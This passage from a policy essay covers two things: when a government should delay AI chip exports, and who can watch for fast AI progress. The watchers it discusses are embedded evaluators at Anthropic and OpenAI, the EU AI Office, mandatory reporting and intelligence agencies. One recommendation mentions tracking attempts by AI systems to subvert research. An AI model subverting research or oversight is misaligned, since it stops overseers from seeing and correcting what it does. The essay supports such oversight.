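If the fast world is 25 percent likely, the expected value is zero for selling now and 3.3 for waiting. Waiting is the best choice when the fast world is between about 13 and 52 percent likely. Below that range the government should sell at once, and above it selling is too risky even if the signpost doesn't appear.

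A government should ask for less evidence before it pauses a chip sale than before it changes its whole strategy. In a related argument, Sarma and colleagues would base security measures on the shorter plausible timelines, because being surprised by a dangerous ability does much more harm than developing tests for it too early.

A government could also use this reasoning to postpone exports forever. Waiting has value only if the government will learn something, so each delay needs an end date and a signpost that someone is measuring. Some losses from waiting are also hard to reverse. A ministry that signs a ten-year contract with a Chinese supplier and trains its staff on that system may not return when Washington is ready to sell. If waiting a year lowered the value of the sale from 10 to 3, selling now would be better than waiting as long as the chance of the fast world was below about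 24 percent.

### Who could watch

Evaluators working inside the labs can see the evidence soonest. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have access like an employee's and would publish its results. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that the six METR staff have desks and company equipment, but can't see customer data, confidential exchanges with lawyers or, in most cases, the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their reports and can redact material only in narrow categories set in advance. METR can say publicly if it finds the redactions excessive. These terms limit Anthropic more than those of the acceleration study, which let it redact anything that wasn't public.

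OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, OpenAI named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company promised access to model checkpoints, source code and training data, depending on what each assessment needs. But Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that such assessments have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen them.

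The projects are also short. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project, and Apollo's will last four months. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz praises the choice of assessors but says the program falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. A larger gap for a government watching for a takeoff is that none of the four projects is meant to measure how much AI speeds up OpenAI's research, something METR did measure at Anthropic. All four concern the models' behavior and OpenAI's safeguards.

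Evaluators with good access can still have more material than they can read. The three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent six days at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

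Evaluators have these powers because the companies agreed to them. Government bodies have more authority, though how much varies. AISI and CAISI have the skills to test models but have relied on developers' cooperation to see unreleased ones. Since August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models under the EU's AI Act, and the Commission can fine developers that break the rules. The act applies mainly to models offered in Europe, so it may not cover a system that an American lab uses only for its own research.

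Chan, Winter and colleagues find that existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover this internal use or don't specify what companies have to measure. They suggest that governments consider requiring companies to report on research automation and requiring certain labs to have auditors on site, much as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at power plants. They also warn that a government with the power to slow research could misuse it by holding back every company except one it favors.

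Confidential reports would let officials see some of the evidence that labs won't show their competitors. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* recommends that governments collect figures on spending, compute use, AI's role in major decisions and attempts by AI systems to subvert research, and perhaps publish only industry-wide totals.

Intelligence agencies are most useful for watching China, where outside evaluators have no comparable access. Satellites can reveal new data centers and power plants, and agencies can follow chip purchases or intercept officials' discussions. They would find it much harder to detect a better algorithm running on chips that a Chinese lab already owns. American law also limits what these agencies can collect on American companies, so they can't simply make up for what the labs withhold. The National Security Council would have to combine foreign intelligence with the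 labs' reports, and would need staff who understand both well enough to notice when the two conflict.
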